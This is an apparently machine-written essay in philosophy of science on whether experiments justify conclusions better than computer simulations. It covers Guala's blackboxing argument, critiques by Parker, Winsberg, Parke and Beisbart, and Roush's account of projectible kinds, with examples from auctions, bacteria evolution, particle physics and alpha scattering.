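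## Guala's argument that experimenters can leave the mechanism unknown

Certifying a circuit can take tens of thousands of interventions, but many questions about a system do not depend on which circuits it has. Francesco Guala argued in his doctoral thesis, *Economics and the Laboratory* (1999), that experimenters can often answer such questions without knowing the mechanism, and that this sets experiments apart from simulations. He published the argument as a book chapter in 2002, and Roush quotes that version.

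Guala was defending experimental economics, in which people make decisions for real money in a laboratory. The sociologist Harry Collins had written in 1991 that these studies were really simulations. Collins argued that when the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, a causal chain connected the electrons to the knobs on his apparatus. He thought no such chain connects the economy to a laboratory game, so the experimenter has to imagine the connection. Guala replied that Collins had compared two different steps, one within Millikan's experiment and one from the laboratory to the outside world. To take the second step, Millikan also had to assume that the electrons in his apparatus had the same charge as those in, say, a chair, which physicists usually take for granted.

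### Simon's account of simulation

Guala turned to the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon for a better way to draw the line. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969, Simon (1996) explains that simulation is possible because systems with different insides can behave in nearly the same way. For example, a device that counts to a thousand needs at least a thousand states and a way to move from each to the next. A wheel with a notch every third of a degree has 1,080 positions, and a row of ten electrical switches has 1,024 settings, so either could be used to build the device.

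People who simulate something usually care about only a few of its properties, so they need to know only the part of its internal structure that affects those properties. Simon accepted that a simulation is no better than its assumptions, but he thought it could still provide new knowledge, because people cannot see everything that follows from what they already know. For example, meteorologists may have the right equations for small volumes of air and still need a computer to work out tomorrow's weather.

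Simon thought that some artificial objects do not simulate their natural counterparts. He wrote that an artificial satellite "is a moon", because the same laws of gravity and inertia govern both.

### Formal and material similarity

Guala built his contrast on this difference. One of his examples is a small sphere attached to a spring, which moves according to the equation

m d²x/dt² + β dx/dt + kx = F(t)

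The charge in a simple electrical circuit follows an equation of the same form:

L d²Q/dt² + R dQ/dt + Q/C = V(t)

| Sphere on a spring | Electrical circuit |
|---|---|
| Displacement, x | Charge, Q |
| Velocity, dx/dt | Current, dQ/dt |
| Mass, m | Inductance, L |
| Friction, β | Resistance, R |
| Stiffness of the spring, k | 1 divided by the capacitance, 1/C |
| Applied force, F | Voltage, V |

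If friction is slight, a one-kilogram sphere on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre oscillates about 1.6 times a second. The charge in a circuit with an inductance of one henry, a capacitance of a hundredth of a farad and little resistance oscillates at the same rate, so an engineer could study the spring by measuring the circuit. Ashby used a similar pair of machines to show that outputs may not reveal a mechanism. Because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, someone running a simulation can also replace an inconvenient mechanism with a convenient one.

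Guala calls this resemblance *formal*, because the two systems share an equation but not the causes that make it true. Another of his examples is the ripple tank, a shallow tray of water in which teachers demonstrate how light waves spread. Water waves and light waves obey the same general wave equation, but for different reasons. Experiments on light later revealed something that nobody could have learned from a ripple tank, which is that light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that the wave theory cannot explain.

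In an experiment, by contrast, the resemblance has to be *material*: the same causal processes must operate in the study system and the target system. Guala says that if different causes are at work in the laboratory, the result is a failed experiment, not a good simulation. Parke points out that he uses "simulation" for physical models such as the ripple tank as well as for computer programs. *A tale of two methods* (Winsberg, 2008) rejects this way of distinguishing experiments from simulations.

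### How blackboxing works

Geologists who want to know how layers of rock formed cannot repeat the process, because it takes thousands of years and involves systems too large to control. Some of them use a computer package called STRATAGEM, which calculates where sediment settles, based on factors such as water movement, sinking ground, global sea level and sediment supply. They have to choose the equations, the starting conditions and the values of any free parameters, and Guala thought all these choices were open to doubt. If the equations leave out a process that shaped the real rocks, the simulated rocks will form without it.

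Now suppose that an economist wants to know what price a market will settle at under certain trading rules. The economist can proceed in three steps:

1. Decide which parts of the real market matter, such as its rules, its traders and what they know.
2. Put together a small market from parts of the same kind, arranged in the same way, and keep out other influences.
3. Let people trade for real money, and record the prices.

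With blackboxing, the economist never has to write down how a trader decides what to offer. The traders may calculate the best offer, follow a rule of thumb or copy one another. Whichever they do, they will do it in the laboratory too, and it will have its usual effect on the price.

Guala wrote that the laboratory system is only *partly* a black box. The economist wrote the trading rules and so knows them, and leaves only the traders' minds unexplained. Guala called simulations "transparent boxes", because one has to specify all the relationships that produce the result. Simon's point that a simulation can ignore detail applies only to detail that does not affect the result. An experimenter can also leave unexplained something that does affect it, provided that the real thing is present in the laboratory.

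The two methods therefore need different prior knowledge. As Roush explains the argument, an experimenter claims only that the sample behaves like the target in the relevant respects, whatever those are. Someone running a simulation has to say what those respects are and how they work, and this more specific claim can be wrong in more ways. Suppose a simulation relies on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 59%, so an experimenter is in a better position only if they are more than 59% sure that the sample behaves like the target.

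Experimenters can therefore blackbox a mechanism only if they have good reason to think that the sample resembles the target. Guala's thesis bases this resemblance on shared material, while Roush bases it on membership of the same kind. *Experiments as Mediators*, a chapter of Guala's later book on experimental economics (2005), adds that nobody can know in advance whether a laboratory result applies outside the laboratory, so researchers have to find out by combining experiments with evidence from the field.

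### Auctions and the winner's curse

Guala's main example is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the winner of an auction to pay more than the item is worth. Economists became interested in it because of auctions in which oil companies bid for offshore drilling rights.

Suppose a tract of seabed is worth $100 million to whichever company wins it, but nobody knows this. Each company makes an independent estimate, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between $70 million and $130 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is usually too high. With two companies, the highest estimate averages $110 million, and with five it averages $120 million. If all five bid what they think the tract is worth, the winner will lose $20 million on average. To avoid this, companies have to bid less than their estimates.

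In 1986, the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin reported that they had reproduced the winner's curse in the laboratory. Their subjects bid for items that were worth the same to everyone, but did not know how much. Kagel and Levin did not need a theory of why people bid too much. Their subjects might have forgotten that the highest bidder probably has the most inflated estimate, or they might have enjoyed winning. If oil executives have the same weakness, it should affect their bids too, whatever its cause.

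Guala thought that this shifted the burden of proof, though it did not prove that oil companies overpay. The laboratory auction had all the features that are relevant according to auction theory, so anyone who thought that oil companies were immune would have to name a difference that mattered. This conclusion is modest because critics can easily suggest differences. For example, executives might have learned from earlier auctions, and the experiment alone can't show whether they have.

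### Experiments with simulated parts

Kagel and Levin used substitutes for some features of the oil auctions. Oil executives are uncertain about a tract's value because seabed surveys are hard to interpret, whereas the laboratory bidders were uncertain because each received a *private signal* of the item's value, drawn at random. Auction theory represents uncertainty as this kind of probability distribution, and Kagel and Levin had to trust that part of the theory. Their experiment could therefore show how people bid when they have such signals, but not whether executives' uncertainty is of that kind. The laboratory bidders also learned an item's true value quickly, but an oil company may wait years to learn what a tract is worth.

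Guala calls such studies *hybrids*, and another of his examples concerns attitudes to risk. Many models in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, assume that the players avoid risk. An experimenter can test such a model by recruiting only people who avoid risk. Their caution is then real, and the experimenter need not know where it comes from. Alternatively, the experimenter can use a method that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf devised in 1979, in which subjects earn lottery tickets instead of money.

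Suppose subjects can earn up to 100 points, and their chance of winning a prize is the square root of the fraction of the points they earn. With 36 points, the chance is 60%. A gamble that yields either 100 points or nothing, with equal probability, gives a 50% chance of the prize. Anyone who wants the prize, including a person who loves risk, should therefore prefer 36 points for certain, even though the gamble yields 50 points on average.

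The experimenter's simulation of caution relies on a theory of choice in which subjects combine the two stages of chance correctly. If they do not, they may take the gamble anyway. The method can help test what a game-theoretic model predicts for cautious players, but it cannot show whether people are cautious.

Because of such cases, Guala thought that simulations and experiments lie on a continuum. In private correspondence, the economist Robert Sugden objected to his treatment of the auction. He asked why it should matter how a laboratory produces uncertainty, since someone studying steam does not care whether coal or a Bunsen burner heated the boiler. Guala answered that the laws of thermodynamics hold for heat from any source, but that economics has few laws that general. Uncertainty from a random draw may affect people differently from uncertainty about oil, and only evidence can show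 whether it does.

### Surprise and confounding

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, developed the idea that shared material makes experiments more powerful. *Experiments versus models* (Morgan, 2005) compares laboratory experiments with mathematical models. Economists explore both by changing one thing and seeing what happens. But an economic model is an artificial world of equations, while an experiment recreates part of the real world with real people. In Morgan's view, economists are therefore more justified in drawing conclusions about the world from an experiment than from a model. Conclusions about a theory are easier to draw from a model, because a mathematical model and a theory are made of the same material.

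Morgan borrows a comparison from the philosopher Rom Harré, who described a laboratory colony of fruit flies as a domesticated version of a natural system. The colony is simpler and easier to control than a wild population, but it still consists of flies. Harré thought it was harder to draw conclusions about nature from equipment that, like a particle accelerator, combines with the material under study to create something new. Morgan notes that the line between the two kinds of equipment is not sharp, and that her argument works best if economic experiments are like the fly colony.

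She also claims that a model can only *surprise* an economist, while an experiment can also *confound* one. A result is surprising if nobody expected it, and confounding if existing theory also cannot explain it. An economist can in principle trace a model's results back to its assumptions, however strange those results are, but people in an experiment can behave in ways that no existing theory explains.

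Guala's example is a classroom market that Edward Chamberlin, an economist at Harvard, described in 1948. He gave students cards that made them buyers or sellers and set the highest price each buyer could pay or the lowest each seller could accept. The students then bargained in pairs. The average price was lower than standard theory predicted, and the number of sales was higher. Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium, the state in which buyers want to buy exactly as much as sellers want to sell.

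Even a market of four people can have more sales than the theory predicts. Suppose one buyer will pay up to $10 and the other up to $6, while one seller will accept $4 and the other wants at least $8. At any single price between $6 and $8, only the first buyer and the first seller can trade, so the theory predicts one sale. But if the $10 buyer happens to meet the $8 seller, they can agree on $9. The $6 buyer and the $4 seller can then agree on $5, which makes two sales.

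Chamberlin could find this out only because his students were free to make such deals. Morgan warns against "over-taming" subjects, by which she means restricting them so tightly that they have to do what the theory predicts. Guala similarly argues that if experimenters pay people to behave as a model assumes, they test at most the effect of the payments.

A confounding result may also come from a fault in the experiment. According to Morgan, experimenters first try to remove such a result by changing the design. If it persists through many repetitions and variations, they start to treat it as a real pattern of behaviour and look for an explanation. This happened with *preference reversals*, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

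### Testing rival hypotheses

Someone could also simulate the four-person market on a computer, but would first have to decide how the traders meet. If the program includes an auctioneer who announces one price to everybody, there will always be one sale. If it pairs buyers and sellers at random and lets them trade whenever both can gain, there will be one sale half the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5. Each program gives the same results whatever real traders would do, so its output is equally probable whether or not its hypothesis is true of the real market, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

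The programs are still useful because they show what each hypothesis predicts, and an experimenter can design a test around the difference. But the evidence has to come from the traders. An experimenter who lets people find their own partners has not assumed either hypothesis, and two sales would count heavily against the one with the auctioneer. If the experimenter instead announced a price and allowed no other trades, the experiment would build in the auctioneer, as the first program does.

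Even a good experiment of this kind may reveal little about the mechanism inside the traders. Suppose the $10 buyer and the $8 seller agree on $9. They may each have calculated how far they could push the other, or they may just have split the difference. An experimenter who blackboxes the traders cannot tell which they did, but an economist who only wants to know how many sales the trading rules produce does not need to.

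Like the shopkeeper with the adding box, the economist may have to choose between possible mechanisms once circumstances change. If a screen displayed the price of every sale, traders who copy others might all move towards the first price they saw, while traders who split the difference might ignore it.

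## The view that simulations can justify conclusions as well as experiments

A program that pairs up imaginary traders cannot show how real traders find each other, but astronomers rely on programs to predict eclipses. Several philosophers have used successes like eclipse prediction to argue against Guala and Morgan. They agree that investigators need a reason to think the study system resembles the target system, but deny that experimenters always have a better reason than simulators do.

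### Experiments on a computer

In *Does matter really matter?* (2009), Parker argues that computer simulations are material experiments. A meteorologist who runs a weather model intervenes on a computer and observes what follows. They put it into a state that represents today's atmosphere, let it run, and read off later states that represent tomorrow's. Because the computer is a physical machine, a hardware fault can spoil the forecast.

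Beisbart (2018), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, replies that experimenters must observe the thing they intervene on, and that people who run simulations rarely observe the computer. Suppose an astronomer sends a program to a network, which runs it on whichever machine is free and returns a printout of a simulated star's surface temperature. The astronomer has learned what the model implies about the star, but nothing about the machine's circuits, and may not know which machine ran the program.

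Beisbart also imagines a genius who can carry out every step of a program in a few milliseconds and makes the same kinds of error as a computer. Her answers would be just as useful as the computer's, even though nobody had experimented on a machine. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, likewise deny that simulations need a physical machine to represent and predict.

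Parker could answer that reading a printout is a way of observing the machine, but this does not explain why anyone should believe the forecast, because a computer running a bad weather model is just as physical as one running a good model. Her argument about similarity is a stronger objection to Guala.

### Relevant similarity

Parker holds that studying one system can justify conclusions about another only if the two are similar in the respects that matter to the question, which may or may not include what they are made of. Her example is weather forecasting. A laboratory tank of moist air contains the same stuff as the atmosphere, but nobody could arrange that air to match today's winds over a continent. A good computer model gives forecasters much better grounds for predicting tomorrow's rain, even though it isn't made of air.

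Size alone can make a materially similar system misleading. In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss cite the philosopher Max Black's observation that too small a copy of a uranium bomb would not explode and too large a copy of a housefly would not fly. Halving the width of a ball of uranium divides its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a larger share of the neutrons escape before splitting another atom. A fly ten times as long would weigh a thousand times as much, but its wings would have only a hundred times the area.

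Frigg and Reiss add that wind tunnel walls cause turbulence that aircraft do not encounter in the open air. On the other hand, the stability of the human ankle depends mainly on the joint's geometry, so a simple mechanical model can predict it well without copying the bone.

Guala could reply that he required the same causes to operate, not just the same materials, and that a small tank of air lacks some of the causes of real weather. The defence is fair but brings him close to Parker's view, because "material similarity" then means similarity in the causes that matter. It also gives forecasters no reason to prefer the tank to a computer simulation.

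### What simulators have to know

Winsberg disputes the contrast between formal and material similarity itself. Suppose an engineer uses a computer with silicon chips to simulate a new silicon device. The computer and the device share a material and some causes, but the engineer does not rely on this similarity, since the program would run equally well on gallium arsenide chips.

Formal similarity is even harder to define, because any two complicated things share some form. A traffic light that turns green, amber and red has three stages in a fixed order, and so does a washing machine that fills, washes and drains. Physicists use flowing liquids to study black holes, but Winsberg thinks that when they call the two formally similar, they can only mean that their best mathematical models of the liquids and the black holes are similar. The same is true of Guala's spring and circuit. A real spring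 will deform if pulled too far, and a real circuit will overheat if the current is too strong, but the two equations leave this out.

Winsberg also objects that, on Guala's definition, people may be unable to tell whether they are doing an experiment. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from a tower on a rotating Earth would land at the foot of the tower, just as a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast. A critic who doubted that the same causes were at work in both cases would have to call the test on the ship a simulation. This objection is weaker, because Guala allowed for failed experiments, in which the causes turn out to differ. Parker suggested defining experiments and simulations by the kind of similarity that investigators aim for. Winsberg rejects this too, because he thinks all investigators aim for a study system that behaves like the target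 in the relevant ways.

In his view, the difference lies in the reasons they give for expecting it to do so. He imagines two physicists who want to understand the jets of gas that form near black holes. One sends a shock wave through a tank of fluid and argues that the tank and the jet are the same kind of system. The other runs a computer simulation and argues that physicists know how to build good models of such jets. To support this argument, the second physicist can draw on the theory of fluids, physical intuition about the flow, and computational tricks that have worked before, such as adding artificial viscosity to the simulated fluid.

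Experimenters also build models, but mostly of their own apparatus, to check that nothing outside is disturbing it. Only simulators have to model the target. Guala had said something similar, but he thought simulators must know the relationships that describe the target's behaviour. Winsberg replies that anyone who knew all of them would not need a simulation. Simulators need only reliable principles for building a model. For example, an astronomer may know Newton's laws without knowing where the planets will be in a century.

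A simulation can be a better guide than an experiment when the principles behind it are good enough. Winsberg thinks a careful simulation of the solar system justifies conclusions about the planets better than almost any experiment he can imagine. If the simulation relies on five independent assumptions, each 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 99.5%. Few people could be that confident in a laboratory model of the planets. Roush answers that a fair comparison between simulations and experiments must hold other things equal.

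Winsberg still grants that experiment came first historically, because people do not rely on principles for building models until they have tested those principles against experiments and observations. He allows that there may have been a time, perhaps before Newton, when nobody knew enough for any simulation to be as reliable as even a crude experiment. But he thinks that time is long past, and that a simulation can now be more reliable than an experiment even though it depends on what earlier experiments established.

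### Two inferences from the same bacteria

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, argues that knowing whether an inference came from an experiment or a simulation is not enough to judge its strength. Her main case is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in February 1988. His group founded twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell, in identical flasks, and by 2010 the populations had passed 50,000 generations.

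After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The researchers had not expected this, since most new mutations are harmful. They attributed the rise to gene variants that stop cells from correcting errors in their DNA. These bacteria do not mix their genes by sex, so when a useful mutation arises in a cell with such a variant, the two spread together. The researchers concluded that the same thing might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory.

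The researchers also used the bacteria to draw a conclusion about fossils. In one population, the average cell size stayed the same for 300 generations, grew by more than 25% over the next 100, and then stayed the same for another 300 before jumping again. They attributed the jumps to rare useful mutations that quickly took over the population. They suggested the same process might explain why some species in the fossil record changed in short bursts.

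The inference about *Salmonella* relies on the material similarity between two closely related bacteria. The inference about fossils requires only that useful mutations were rare and that the populations had used up their existing variation in fitness, as eventually happens in a constant environment. It does not depend on what the ancient organisms were made of, so an experimenter with living organisms in a flask may be relying on a similarity that has little to do with their material.

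This is a good argument against defining experiments by material similarity, but it does not count against blackboxing. The bacteria evolved by real mutation and selection, and the researchers could draw either conclusion without first predicting which mutations would arise.

Parke agrees that experiments are usually better when people know little about the target. To find out what a new combination of drugs does to the human body, she would trust tests on mice, or better still on human volunteers, over a computer simulation. But chemists know enough about bonds to calculate how the angles in DNA's backbone would change if they replaced some of its atoms with others. An experiment would cost more and leave them no better informed.

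### Surprises in programs and in maize

Parke also rejects the idea that experiments are special because they can surprise people in ways that simulations cannot. One of her examples is Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. Researchers wanted to study a population that could not adapt, so they ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed the mutants that had improved. The population still adapted. The organisms had evolved to detect the inputs used in the test environment and perform worse there, so they were not killed.

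Morgan had claimed that only experiments can confound people, by producing results that existing theory cannot explain. Parke suggests that this depends on whether the system being studied contains an unknown mechanism. For example, the geneticist Barbara McClintock discovered from the mottled patterns of maize that some genes move from one place on a chromosome to another, when biologists believed that genes had fixed positions.

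Parke thinks simulations can contain hidden mechanisms of a sort. In the program Sugarscape, for example, simulated individuals follow simple rules for finding and eating sugar, and migrations and an unequal distribution of wealth emerge in the population. But she concedes that experiments are arguably much better for finding unknown mechanisms inside individuals or molecules.

This concession matters to anyone who wants to discover a hidden mechanism. If someone had simulated maize before McClintock's discovery, they would have given every gene a fixed position, and no number of runs would have produced a gene that moved. The Avida researchers discovered something real about their program, but they would have needed other evidence to conclude that bacteria behave the same way.

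### Results that follow from the assumptions

Beisbart bases a general argument on this difference. He calls an investigation *over-controlled* if the assumptions needed to carry it out already imply the result. He argues that simulations are over-controlled and experiments are not.

His example is the experiment that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published in 1887. Many physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether and that the Earth moves through it too. Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles, and brought them together again to form a pattern of light and dark bands. If the Earth was moving through the ether, turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern by a number of bands equal to

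2*Lv*²/(*λc*²)

Here *L* is the length of each path, *v* is the Earth's speed through the ether, *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *c* is its speed. For a path of 11 metres, a speed of 30 kilometres per second and a wavelength of 550 nanometres, the predicted shift is 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley observed less than a twentieth of that.

A simulation of the experiment gives no evidence about the ether, because the programmer has to choose the value of *v*. If they enter 30 kilometres per second, the simulated pattern shifts by 0.4 of a band, and if they enter zero, it does not shift.

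The laws of nature may also determine the result of a real experiment, but that does not make it over-controlled, because the experimenter does not have to assume those laws. Someone can send water down a channel to see how it flows without knowing the equations for fluids, but a programmer needs those equations to simulate the flow. Some simulations use random numbers, but Beisbart argues that scientists usually keep the random variation too small to affect the results they care about. Those results then still follow from the assumptions.

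As Simon pointed out, people can learn from working out what their assumptions imply. *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments* (Arnold, 2011) describes simulations as tools for this. Beisbart adds that they can model possible experiments. Choosing the starting conditions represents the intervention, and reading the output represents the observation. A cosmologist can therefore simulate different distributions of matter in the early universe, which nobody could set up in reality. If the simulated galaxies look nothing like real ones, something in the model is wrong, but the cosmologist needs observations of real galaxies to find that out.

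Beisbart admits that it may be hard to say exactly which assumptions an investigation needs. On his view, an economist who over-tames traders, in Morgan's sense, is not really experimenting on how they trade.

### Old problems and a new one

Frigg and Reiss think philosophers have exaggerated how new the issues raised by simulations are. People who run simulations study a stand-in for the target, as do people who expose mice to smoke to learn about cancer in humans. Computers can handle equations that nobody can solve on paper, but this does not change what the equations are about. For example, the equations for a pendulum with a hinge in its arm require a computer when the hinge is free but not when it is locked, yet the symbols stand for the same positions and angles in both cases.

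They make a partial exception for a version of Duhem's problem. If a model solved correctly on paper does not fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong. If a computer model does not fit, the fault may lie in the assumptions or in the method of calculation. When it does fit, two errors may have cancelled out.

Suppose a colony of 1,000 bacteria grows to 1,500 in an hour. A programmer models it with the equation d*x*/d*t* = 0.5*x*, which implies 1,649 bacteria after an hour. But the program updates the number only once an hour, so it adds half of 1,000 and gives the right answer, 1,500. If the programmer made it update every minute, it would solve the equation more accurately and give about 1,645, which is further from the actual number.

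Frigg and Reiss's arguments count against Guala's emphasis on materials, but not against his point about prior knowledge. If simulations have the same problems as other mathematical models, they too depend on assumptions about how the target works.

### Simulation in the search for the Higgs boson

Physicists often use simulations as part of an experiment. *Computer simulations and experiments* (Massimi and Bhimji, 2015) examines how they did so in the search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by the standard theory of particle physics. The Higgs boson breaks up into other particles almost at once, so physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva looked for an unusually large number of collisions that produced those particles with a certain combined mass, which turned out to be about 125 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). They first had to know how many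 such collisions to expect from processes that did not involve the Higgs boson. They call these collisions the *background*.

The ATLAS detector team simulated more than ten billion collisions. They generated the particles that theory predicted, calculated how the detector would respond, and then used software to reconstruct the particles from the simulated signals. They used the same software on real signals so that it would make the same mistakes on both. If it found only half of the simulated tracks, for example, they could double the number it found in the real data.

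Some Higgs bosons decay into two photons. The detector recorded so many photon pairs that physicists could estimate the background from real data, by fitting a smooth curve to the counts on either side of 125 GeV. Other Higgs bosons decay into four leptons (the family of particles that includes electrons), and the detector recorded far fewer of these events. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so a count of 10,000 is uncertain by about 1% and a count of nine by about a third. For the four-lepton events, the physicists therefore simulated the background, and adjusted some of it to match real collisions that should not have involved a Higgs boson. They could reduce the random error by simulating more collisions, but this would not correct mistakes in the theory behind the simulation.

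Massimi and Bhimji use this case against the claim that experiments are superior because they interact causally with the target. They say that causal interaction might mean adjusting a quantity to fit observed data, tracking how one quantity affects another, or inferring that something exists because a signal stands out from a known background. They argue that the ATLAS simulations did all three, and so were on a par with experiments. The philosopher Margaret Morrison went further, holding that the discovery depended logically and causally on simulation. Massimi and Bhimji disagree, because the two-photon background did not directly require simulation.

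They make a good case that a simulation can replace a measurement within an experiment, and sometimes improve on it. They are less convincing that simulations in general can justify conclusions as well as experiments. The team could simulate collisions with or without the Higgs boson, but needed real collisions to find out which simulation was right.

### Simulations as instruments

More recent work often rejects the idea that a simulation must be either a model or an experiment. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, argues that simulations are instruments that people use to explore models and carry out experiments. Some philosophers object that a simulation involves too many kinds of expertise and too many components to be a mere instrument. Alvarado replies that the telescope also involved many kinds of expertise and many components.

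On this view, scientists have to justify their trust in a simulation. Alvarado thinks they need sound theory, suitable data and empirical evidence for its results, whereas drivers may assume without evidence that others will stop at a red light.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on simulation, revised in February 2026, calls the instrument view an outlier. It also describes Juan Durán's 2024 view that simulation is a scientific methodology in its own right, not just something between theory and experiment. In 2020, Giuseppe Primiero used "simulation" to mean a whole process of experimentation, from designing a model and writing the program to studying the output.

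Comparing simulations to instruments is useful because it directs attention to testing and calibration. But a telescope receives light from the star it observes, whereas a weather model receives no signal from the rain it predicts. In this respect a simulation is more like a slide rule, which can help someone apply a formula but cannot show whether it was the right formula.

### What remains of Guala's argument

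The critics are right that material similarity does not guarantee a good inference, and that experiments are not always the better method. Guala can accept both points and keep his argument about blackboxing, because it concerns cases where people do not know the mechanism. For example, doctors who do not know how the liver breaks down a mixture of two drugs can still test the mixture on volunteers. The volunteers' livers are made of much the same material as the patients', but if the volunteers are young and healthy and the patients are old and ill, the doctors may get the wrong answer.

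## When a result carries over from the system studied to the system of interest

Doctors can reduce this risk by testing the drugs on older volunteers with liver disease, but they still need a reason to think that the volunteers' livers will respond as the patients' do. Roush argues that an experiment justifies its answer better than any comparable simulation if the experimenters have such a reason and if something they do not know affects the result. This claim is narrower than Guala's or Morgan's, and it does not depend on shared material.

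### Comparing the two methods fairly

A simulation of a simple, familiar system can be more reliable than an experiment on a complicated, unfamiliar one, so it is false that every good experiment is better than every simulation. A weaker claim, that for every simulation there is a better experiment on some other question, is true but unimportant, because for every experiment there is also a better simulation on some other question.

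Roush compares an experiment and a simulation that address the same question, which must have a definite answer about the actual world. The two investigators have the same background knowledge and skill, and each has whatever equipment or computing power the work requires. The claim does not cover simulations that people use to explore a topic or find hypotheses worth testing.

Parker and Winsberg pointed out that simulations of the weather and of black holes are better than any experiment people can do on the same materials. Roush replies that this shows only what is practical. Nobody can experiment on a black hole, but we can still ask how good the evidence would be if somebody could.

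### The simulation that Geiger and Marsden's rivals could have run

Geiger and Marsden wanted to know at what angles alpha particles scatter from thin gold foil. Someone simulating this in 1909 with a modern computer, but with no more knowledge of physics than they had, could program in the charge and mass of an alpha particle and the law by which charges repel each other. But the program would also need a model of the gold atom, and nobody knew an atom's radius, its exact number of electrons or where its positive charge was.

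These choices determine the answer. Suppose an alpha particle with an energy of five million electronvolts meets a gold atom of the size now known. If the positive charge fills the atom evenly, the atom can deflect the particle by at most about 0.02 degrees. But a particle that approaches the centre head-on comes straight back if all the positive charge is there. The simulator could program both atoms, but this would only work out the consequences of each model, as Thomson and Rutherford did on paper, and would not show which model describes real atoms.

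Geiger and Marsden used real gold atoms, so they did not have to choose between Thomson's and Rutherford's models of the atom. They needed to know only that the atoms were deflecting the particles, and they could be fairly sure of that because the foil was made of atoms and was very thin. Their result could be used to test both models because it did not depend on either.

The test was not decisive at first, because Thomson's model could still explain the result if atoms were small enough. An evenly filled ball of charge could send the particle in this example straight back if its radius were less than about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, some 2,000 times smaller than a gold atom. Rutherford thought an atom that small was implausible, but he was also asking physicists to accept several new ideas together. These included the nucleus and large deflections from a single collision, which Thomson's model explained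 as the sum of many small ones. Most physicists ignored Rutherford's 1911 paper until he and Niels Bohr, who joined him in Manchester in 1912, began to derive further predictions about radioactivity, chemistry and the light that atoms emit.

The experiment therefore gave a good answer to the question of how alpha particles scatter before physicists agreed on the atom's structure. A later simulator could have programmed an atom with a nucleus and got the scattering right, but only by using what physicists had learned from experiments. Roush concludes that simulation is always "one step behind", in the sense that a simulator needs more background knowledge than an experimenter to answer the same question.

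### Roush's two conditions

An experiment has this advantage when two conditions hold:

1. The answer depends on a feature of the world that the investigator does not know, and does not need to know in order to interpret the result.
2. The sample and the target belong to the same kind, and belonging to that kind is a good reason to expect them to share the unknown feature.

A kind is *projectible* to a property if observing the property in some members justifies expecting it in the others. Gold supports this inference unusually well. Physicists think that all atoms of an element share every property that does not depend on their surroundings, apart from differences between isotopes (forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons). They could therefore expect the charge in other gold atoms to be distributed as it was in the foil.

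If nothing unknown affects the answer, a simulation can be as good as an experiment. Parke's chemists, for example, know enough to calculate the angles in an altered strand of DNA. An experiment may still be a useful check, because someone can know enough to answer a question without knowing that they do.

Protein folding is an intermediate case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, sometimes too fast for instruments to follow each atom. Researchers who simulate folding know a lot about the individual atoms but have to estimate the forces that the whole chain produces in water. They check their estimates by comparing the simulated folding rates and final shapes with measured ones. A match gives them some reason to trust the simulated steps in between. An experimenter who could watch those steps in a real protein would not need to estimate the forces, because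 the actual forces would already be acting on it.

Roush thinks this matters even when an experiment is impractical, because people's decisions affect which experiments will be possible later. For example, governments have repeatedly considered destroying the last official stocks of the smallpox virus. As long as we don't know everything about how the virus works, there are questions that only experiments on it could answer, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

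### Why shared material is neither sufficient nor necessary

A rubber ball and a rubber tyre are made of the same material, but bouncing the ball does not show how the tyre will grip a wet road. Even with gold, knowing that every atom contained the same amount of positive charge would not have been enough, because the charge could have been distributed differently in each atom.

Overall resemblance is not enough either. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but someone estimating the density of green jadeite should measure the lavender jadeite, because it is the same mineral.

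A result can also carry over between systems made of different materials. A solid cube as wide as the inside of a hollow cylinder won't fit into it because the cube's corners get in the way. Someone who tries this with wooden objects can expect the same result with plastic ones.

Manufactured objects can form projectible kinds too. Testers drive on a few tyres of one model and publish grip and steering ratings for the whole model. Neither the testers nor the drivers who use the ratings need the rubber's recipe, which may be a trade secret, because the factory makes every tyre of that model the same way. By contrast, someone simulating the tyre would have to know how the rubber's structure affects its grip.

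The question determines how narrow the kind must be. To find out how the liver responds to a drug, researchers may have to restrict both the sample and the conclusion to, say, men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis. For other questions, a broader kind may be enough. A chemical may damage the same organ in mice and humans, for example, because both are mammals. Roush notes that critics dispute how often animal tests predict human reactions.

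In Roush's most extreme example, aliens made of an unknown material look just like humans, live among them for generations and never behave outside the human range. A psychologist who unknowingly included some of these aliens in a behavioural experiment could still draw conclusions about humans, because the relevant kind is defined by behaviour. Some researchers hope language models can stand in for human subjects in the same way.

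### How anyone can know that a kind is projectible

The second condition is hard to check because it requires confidence that two things share a property nobody has yet observed in either. Roush says this confidence must come from background knowledge, but offers no general method for acquiring it.

The evidence that a result carries over is usually indirect. Members of the kind may have agreed in many other properties, or something may explain their similarity, such as a factory's shared production process. Experimenters can also test a wider range of samples. Geiger and Marsden tried other metals, from aluminium to lead, and found that all of them reflected some alpha particles.

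A result can fail to carry over even when there is good reason to expect that it will. Natural gold has only one stable isotope, so its atoms all weigh the same. Physicists in 1909, who did not know about isotopes, had good reason to think this was true of every element, but it is not true of lead, whose average atomic weight varies from one ore to another.

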